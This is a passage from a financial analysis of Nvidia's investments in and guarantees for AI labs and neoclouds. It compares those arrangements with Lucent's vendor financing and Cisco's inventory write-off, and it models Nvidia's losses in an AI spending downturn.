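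The third reply is that the investments are small for a company of Nvidia's size. Kress said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, which she called "a small fraction" of the free cash flow it expected over the same period, though she didn't define the period. Nvidia can afford the sum, since it made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October alone.

But the size of the investment matters less than the size of the sales that depend on it. In the same speech, Kress said that labs Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would provide roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of this financial year. Adding the next two quarters and its $130 billion forecast for the fourth, the year's total should be about $424 billion. If revenue then grew by 75%, the next year's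 total would be about $741 billion, and a quarter of that is $185 billion.

Even if the labs spent the whole $50 billion on Nvidia's chips in that one year, they would need $135 billion from elsewhere, so Nvidia isn't funding most of these sales itself. It does expect $185 billion of sales to companies that it thinks need its financial help, though some of them would presumably buy many chips without it.

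The other three-quarters should come from customers with strong credit, or from customers backed by such companies. Those customers are also spending heavily. Google had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations*. Its other businesses can pay for its chips, but it might buy fewer if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped renting them.

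### False sales and fragile sales

In a false sale, the customer doesn't want the goods, can quietly return them, or pays with money the seller has secretly provided. An auditor should catch this. A fragile sale is real, but the customer can buy again only if somebody keeps giving it money. Fragile sales break no rules, and a company can report them for years without misleading anyone about what it has sold.

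No public evidence shows that Nvidia's sales to the labs' cloud providers are fictitious. Customers take the chips, run them at full capacity and want more than Nvidia can make. But many of these sales are at risk, because OpenAI still depends on investors, who became harder to convince in the autumn. When OpenAI struggled to raise even $20 billion, the danger to Nvidia was smaller future orders.

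### Lucent and Winstar

Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker, had both false and fragile sales. AT&T spun it off in 1996, the year Congress opened local telephone markets to competition. Dozens of new carriers wanted to build networks but had few customers and could not borrow enough, so Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment.

*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Nvidia's investments with Lucent's financing of its customers. By 2000 Lucent had committed $8.1 billion to this financing, including loans and guarantees. That was 24% of its annual revenue of $33.6 billion.

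One of the largest borrowers was Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar spent much of the money on Lucent equipment, so the loans came back to Lucent as revenue. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had also pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could meet its quarterly sales targets.

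Lucent stopped lending in 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April, owing Lucent roughly $700 million. A federal appeals court later upheld an order for Lucent to return a $188 million repayment it had received from Winstar a few months before the bankruptcy. The SEC also accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, some of it from Winstar. Lucent settled the SEC case in 2004 without admitting or denying the charges and paid a $25 million penalty.

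Many other carriers failed too, and Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for unpaid bills and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years. Its revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, even excluding the businesses it had spun off. Lost sales hurt Lucent more than bad loans did, and the same would probably be true of Nvidia.

OpenAI's position is much like Winstar's. It is growing faster than lenders will finance, and its main equipment supplier is covering part of the shortfall.

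Nvidia's support is also large by Lucent's standard once the guarantee is included. In the four quarters to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of about $362 billion, counting the $68.1 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to January:

50 ÷ 362 ≈ 14%

(50 + 105) ÷ 362 ≈ 43%

The first figure, which covers only the investments in frontier labs, is well below Lucent's 24%. The second is well above it but overstates the present risk, because the guarantee doesn't take effect until 2028 at the earliest. The same support would be about 21% of the $741 billion of revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for its next financial year.

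Lucent's situation was not comparable to Nvidia's. Lucent was short of cash and pushed equipment on customers who had no use for it yet, whereas Nvidia is very profitable and can't make enough chips to meet demand. Lucent also lent money to its customers, so the most it could gain from the financing was repayment with interest. Nvidia holds shares in OpenAI, which rank behind lenders' claims if OpenAI fails but could be worth far more than a loan if it succeeds.

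Burry's comparison of Nvidia to Cisco may be better than the one to Lucent, because a chip shortage gives Nvidia little protection in the long run. Cisco could not get enough parts in 2000 either, and it ordered heavily from its suppliers to catch up. When its customers stopped buying in 2001, it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. If the labs ran out of money, Nvidia might still have to pay for parts for chips that nobody had ordered.

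### Whether March weakened the loop

Cutting the investment to $30 billion weakened the loop, at least as a flow of cash. The new amount comes to $6 billion for each of the five gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity that OpenAI announced at the same time, or about 15% of a chip bill of $40 billion per gigawatt. The September plan would have covered 21% to 28%. Nvidia now expects to supply OpenAI with 12 gigawatts in total, worth perhaps $450 billion, and its investment would cover about 7% of that.

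OpenAI also became freer to spend the money elsewhere, since neither company has announced any link between the February investment and the installation of Nvidia systems.

The Ohio guarantee changed how Nvidia helps OpenAI. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on its rent, and the money would then go to SB Energy, which will not be buying the chips, so it would not come back to Nvidia as chip sales. The guarantee also cannot have inflated any revenue Nvidia has reported so far, because the first phase of the campus opens in 2028.

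The guarantee does make future sales depend on Nvidia. Hong calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since Nvidia is helping to finance the buildings that will create demand for its chips. Without the guarantee, SB Energy might have borrowed less, paid more for its loans or built a smaller campus, and Nvidia would have had fewer gigawatts to fill. Semafor compares Nvidia to someone who cosigns a lease. It also compares it to AIG, the insurer that guaranteed risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis. AIG had promised to cover many losses that came at the same time, and Nvidia could face the same problem if several labs failed at once.

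Nvidia's newest arrangement with the neoclouds comes closer to paying for its own sales than anything it has announced with OpenAI. Lenders usually want a neocloud to have a long-term tenant before they will finance a data centre. Nvidia now promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, and takes a share of the rent above the amount it guarantees. "We're not making loans," Kress told analysts in August, and said Nvidia would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

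That will happen if tenants rent the capacity. If they don't, Nvidia will be paying a customer for the use of chips it has just sold to that customer. The accounting rules would require Nvidia to subtract those payments from its revenue unless it needs the computing and pays a fair price for it. On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" and would be selective about whom it supported.

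## What Nvidia now owns and has guaranteed

Nvidia kept making large investments after March 2026. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, compared with $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). That was almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares.

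Some of this money was for the $30 billion in OpenAI and the $10 billion in Anthropic, which Nvidia had agreed to before Huang spoke. But even if it paid both in full during those nine months, it spent a lot on other companies:

58.1 − 30 − 10 = $18.1 billion

This doesn't contradict Huang, whose remarks in March were about OpenAI and Anthropic only.

### Old promises and new investments

Nvidia spent $26.6 billion on shares from February to April, $15.8 billion from May to July and $15.7 billion from August to October. Nvidia does not say how much went to each company, but its filings narrow the range of possible amounts.

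On 26 April Nvidia's unpaid commitments to all companies totaled $27 billion, all due by January 2027, so it had paid OpenAI at least $3 billion of the $30 billion. By 26 July, according to Nvidia's quarterly report, $18 billion was still due by that January, so OpenAI had received at least $12 billion unless the two companies had postponed some of the payments.

Anthropic's May funding round gives a clue about the other promise. Suppose Nvidia had already bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the February valuation of $380 billion. The May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money, so Nvidia would have gained:

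10 × (900 ÷ 380) − 10 ≈ $13.7 billion

Nvidia has to raise the stated value of a private stake when similar shares sell for more. Yet from May to July it recorded gains of only $4.9 billion on all its private stakes. At most, then, it held about $3.6 billion of Anthropic shares bought at the February price. (This assumes that its shares were similar enough to those sold in May for the full increase to count.)

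So at least $6.4 billion of the 2025 promise was probably still unpaid in May. Much of the $10 billion that Nvidia spent on Anthropic in November may have been money it had already promised in 2025, although the September reports said Nvidia was still considering that purchase. Nvidia could also have let the rest of the promise lapse.

| By | Paid towards OpenAI's $30 billion | Paid towards Anthropic's first $10 billion |
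|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | Nothing | $0 to $3.6 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $3 billion to $18.6 billion | $0 to $3.6 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $12 billion to $30 billion | $0 to $10 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $12 billion to $30 billion | $0 to $10 billion |

The top of each OpenAI range is unlikely, because Nvidia would then have invested almost nothing in other private companies. SoftBank's timetable of three equal instalments would also fit Nvidia's figures, but neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has confirmed a timetable.

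The change in unpaid commitments also shows roughly how much Nvidia newly agreed to invest. It owed $27 billion in late April, spent $31.5 billion over the next six months and still owed $20 billion in October:

20 + 31.5 − 27 = $24.5 billion

Nvidia therefore agreed to about $24.5 billion of new investments in the six months after April, or more if any of the earlier commitments lapsed.

### Who received the money

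Most of Nvidia's newer announced investments are much smaller than the one in OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius, a neocloud, in March. From March to early September, Nvidia also committed at least $6.5 billion to makers of photonics and other optical equipment, which carries data as light. In August it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus. The largest purchase was $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November.

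The optical companies are mainly suppliers. Nvidia needs their parts to connect its chips, so these investments help it make more hardware but don't give its customers money to buy that hardware.

Kress said Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic account for at most $40 billion of that, so nearly $10 billion went, or will go, to other labs.

The $50 billion probably includes money that Nvidia had promised but not yet paid. Nvidia's *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026) reports net spending on private stakes of $1.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025 and $17.4 billion in the following year. Nvidia spent another $31 billion in the six months to July 2026. The total of $49.7 billion covers private companies of every kind, and the labs are very unlikely to have received all of it.

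### $99 billion or $90.7 billion

Press reports in September put Nvidia's investments at $99 billion, while another count for July puts them at about $90.7 billion. Both figures come from the same quarterly report, but the smaller one leaves out two items.

| Holding on 26 July 2026 | Value | How Nvidia values it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in private companies | $47.9 billion | Cost, adjusted when similar shares sell at a different price |
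| Stakes in public companies, listed as current assets | $42.8 billion | Mostly market prices |
| Public shares that Nvidia cannot sell until December 2027 | $5.0 billion | Market prices |
| Stakes in companies that finance infrastructure | $3.3 billion | Cost, plus Nvidia's share of their profits or losses |
| Total | $99.0 billion | |

The first two lines add up to $90.7 billion. Adding only the two main lines on Nvidia's balance sheet gives a third figure, $93.9 billion. That sum leaves out the locked-up public shares, which Nvidia lists under "other assets," and includes the infrastructure stakes, which it lists under non-marketable securities.

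Nvidia paid much less for the shares than the $99 billion they were worth. Its Intel shares had cost $5 billion and, according to Dina, were worth $30 billion at the end of June. By late July, its private stakes were also worth $8.8 billion more than it had paid for them.

The Next Web's headline for Dina's article described the $99 billion as shares in "the companies that buy its chips". That description fits the labs and neoclouds better than Intel, which makes its own processors and was Nvidia's largest public holding.

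Nvidia's publicly traded holdings can lose value quickly. On 30 June its six largest disclosed stakes, including $21 billion of SpaceX, were worth at least $59 billion. Less than four weeks later, all its public holdings together were worth $47.7 billion. Nvidia sold $7.2 billion of shares during that quarter, which may explain part of the drop, but falling prices must account for at least $4 billion of it.

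Nvidia could not have sold most of its public holdings quickly. It reported that in July, $36.9 billion of them, more than three-quarters of the total, were under short-term lock-ups. This weakens Dina's contrast between the public holdings and the private stakes, which nobody can sell "on a bad morning".

Nvidia also received warrants from public companies between May and July. The warrants let it buy $4.8 billion of shares over the next three to five years, and Nvidia valued them at $824 million.

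### How the gains reach Nvidia's profit

Nvidia revalues its shares in public companies every quarter and records the change as a gain or loss, even if it has sold nothing. It adds these gains and losses, interest and other items to its operating profit to get its profit before tax.

Nvidia's investment gains have shrunk during 2026. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports gains of $15.9 billion for February to April and $7.8 billion for May to July. In the October quarter they were $1.8 billion, according to Osmonbekov. The gains made up about 23% of profit before tax in the February to April quarter and about 2% in the October quarter.

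Investment gains can make Nvidia's profits misleading. Its operating profit rose by 19% between the April and July quarters, but its net profit rose by only 2% because those gains halved. Nvidia also publishes an adjusted profit that excludes the gains. For the April quarter, the adjusted profit was $45.5 billion, compared with a net profit of $58.3 billion.

The $1.8 billion net gain for October includes a $1 billion loss on private stakes, so Nvidia gained about $2.8 billion on its other shares. The loss is small for Nvidia, but the company had written down its private stakes by only $150 million in the previous six months. A company usually records such a loss when it decides a stake is worth less than its stated value, or when similar shares sell at a lower price.

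Nvidia generally leaves a private stake at its previous value until someone sells similar shares. It writes the stake down if it finds the value impaired, but it can't write it up just because the company it invested in is doing well. The stated value can therefore be months out of date.

OpenAI is a good example. Nvidia's new shares cost $30 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, after all the round's money. In November OpenAI sold shares to other investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. If Nvidia had paid in full and its shares were similar enough, they would now be worth:

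30 × (1,250 ÷ 852) ≈ $44 billion

Nvidia would record a gain of $14 billion in the quarter to January 2027, even though OpenAI had struggled to find buyers at that price.

If OpenAI then listed at a valuation of $1 trillion, the same shares would be worth about $35 billion, and Nvidia would record a loss of $9 billion. It would have reported a large gain and then a large loss without buying or selling any OpenAI shares. After the listing, Nvidia would have to value its shares at the market price every quarter.

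### Guarantees and other promises

Nvidia's guarantees are now larger than its share portfolio. Kress told analysts on 17 November that they came to $118 billion, including the $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centre, according to Osmonbekov. Fortune (2026) had reported a total of $108.5 billion in August, so the guarantees outside Ohio grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Kress said in August that Nvidia would support another frontier lab, and the increase may include that support.

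The original $3.5 billion covers data centre leases that neoclouds have signed. Nvidia's exposure falls as they pay their rent over five to seven years, and they have set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss.

Nvidia's promises to pay for unused neocloud capacity totaled $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. They typically last six years and shrink as other customers use the capacity. DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元* adds that the promises take effect only after the neoclouds raise more funding.

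A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia will therefore end up with the capacity mostly when demand is weak and the capacity is hardest to use or resell. In July, Nvidia expected to owe nothing under these agreements before its 2028 financial year, then $6 billion to $8 billion a year for the first four years.

Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data centre leases that it plans to hand over to other companies. The leases last about 15 years and start in its 2028 and 2029 financial years. If nobody takes them over, Nvidia will have to pay the rent itself.

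Assuming the leases haven't changed since July, these promises add up to more than Nvidia's shares were worth then:

118 + 32 + 20 = $170 billion

Nvidia may guarantee more through the $500 billion financing plan it announced in August with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The six firms will decide which projects to finance, but Nvidia wrote that it may guarantee part of the residual value of some projects. If it guaranteed a tenth of the $500 billion, its total guarantees would rise by $50 billion.

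Like the letter of intent for the $100 billion investment, these arrangements may never lead to definitive agreements.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are larger than all of this. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers in October at $540 billion, including $390 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity.

### What a bad year could cost

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "kind of double exposed". If AI spending falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its stakes in AI companies will lose value. It could also have to pay out on its guarantees.

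Suppose Nvidia is still its current size when AI spending falls sharply around 2030, with all of the Ohio guarantee in force. Its revenue falls by half, from $115.8 billion a quarter to about $58 billion, roughly what it was in the same quarter of 2025, and stays there for a year. If its gross margin and operating expenses don't change, its operating profit falls from $77.5 billion a quarter to about $34 billion.

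Suppose also that the $99 billion of shares Nvidia owns lose half their value, that nobody rents the neocloud capacity that year, and that customers default on everything Nvidia has guaranteed, but new tenants or buyers cover 60% of the $118 billion.

| Over one year | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Lost operating profit | $174 billion |
| Fall in the value of its shares | $50 billion |
| Payments under guarantees | $47 billion |
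| Unused neocloud capacity | $8 billion |
| Total | $279 billion |

Nvidia would still have about $136 billion of operating profit for the year, enough to cover the other three losses and leave $31 billion before tax. The percentages are invented, and a worse slump could easily wipe out the $31 billion. If the slump came in 2027, the Ohio guarantee would not yet apply.

Kisner is right that the losses would come together, but in this example lost chip sales would cost Nvidia more than three times as much as the fall in share prices. If every share in the July portfolio became worthless, Nvidia would lose less than one quarter's revenue, or about four months of operating profit at its latest rate. Kisner also said Nvidia's cash flow lets it afford the investments.

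The example leaves out the $390 billion of supply commitments, which may be the biggest danger. At half its current sales, Nvidia would spend about $58 billion a year making its products, so the commitments would cover almost seven years of supplies. Most of the commitments it had in July were due within about two and a half years. Nvidia can cancel or postpone some of them before it places firm orders, but a loss of even a tenth of the $390 billion would exceed the $31 billion left over.

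### What Kress has said about future investing

Nvidia's current income has not covered all its spending. In the six months to July it had free cash flow of $69.9 billion, the cash left from its operations after buying equipment. It spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares, $39 billion on buying back its own and $6.3 billion on dividends, a total of almost $88 billion. In June it borrowed $25 billion.

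On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority". She also wanted to help suppliers who needed capital to expand, which she called "a very great use of our capital". She was more cautious about helping customers finance data centres, saying it was "a lot of work to understand if those are the right types of investments". Nvidia would first look closely at each customer's strength and plans.

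Kisner expected Kress to continue Huang's approach with "a little more conservatism". Even then, it was unclear how long she would set the policy. On the same call, Wheatley reported, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, insisted that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but the board reinstated him six days later. Huang may be less cautious than Kress, since he had said in August that he regretted not investing more in the labs.

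Nvidia's planned share buybacks would leave less money for new stakes in other companies. Kress said Nvidia intended to spend the remaining $227.3 billion of its buyback programme by the end of its 2028 financial year, in January 2028. That would take about $45 billion a quarter, roughly twice what it spent on buybacks between August and October.
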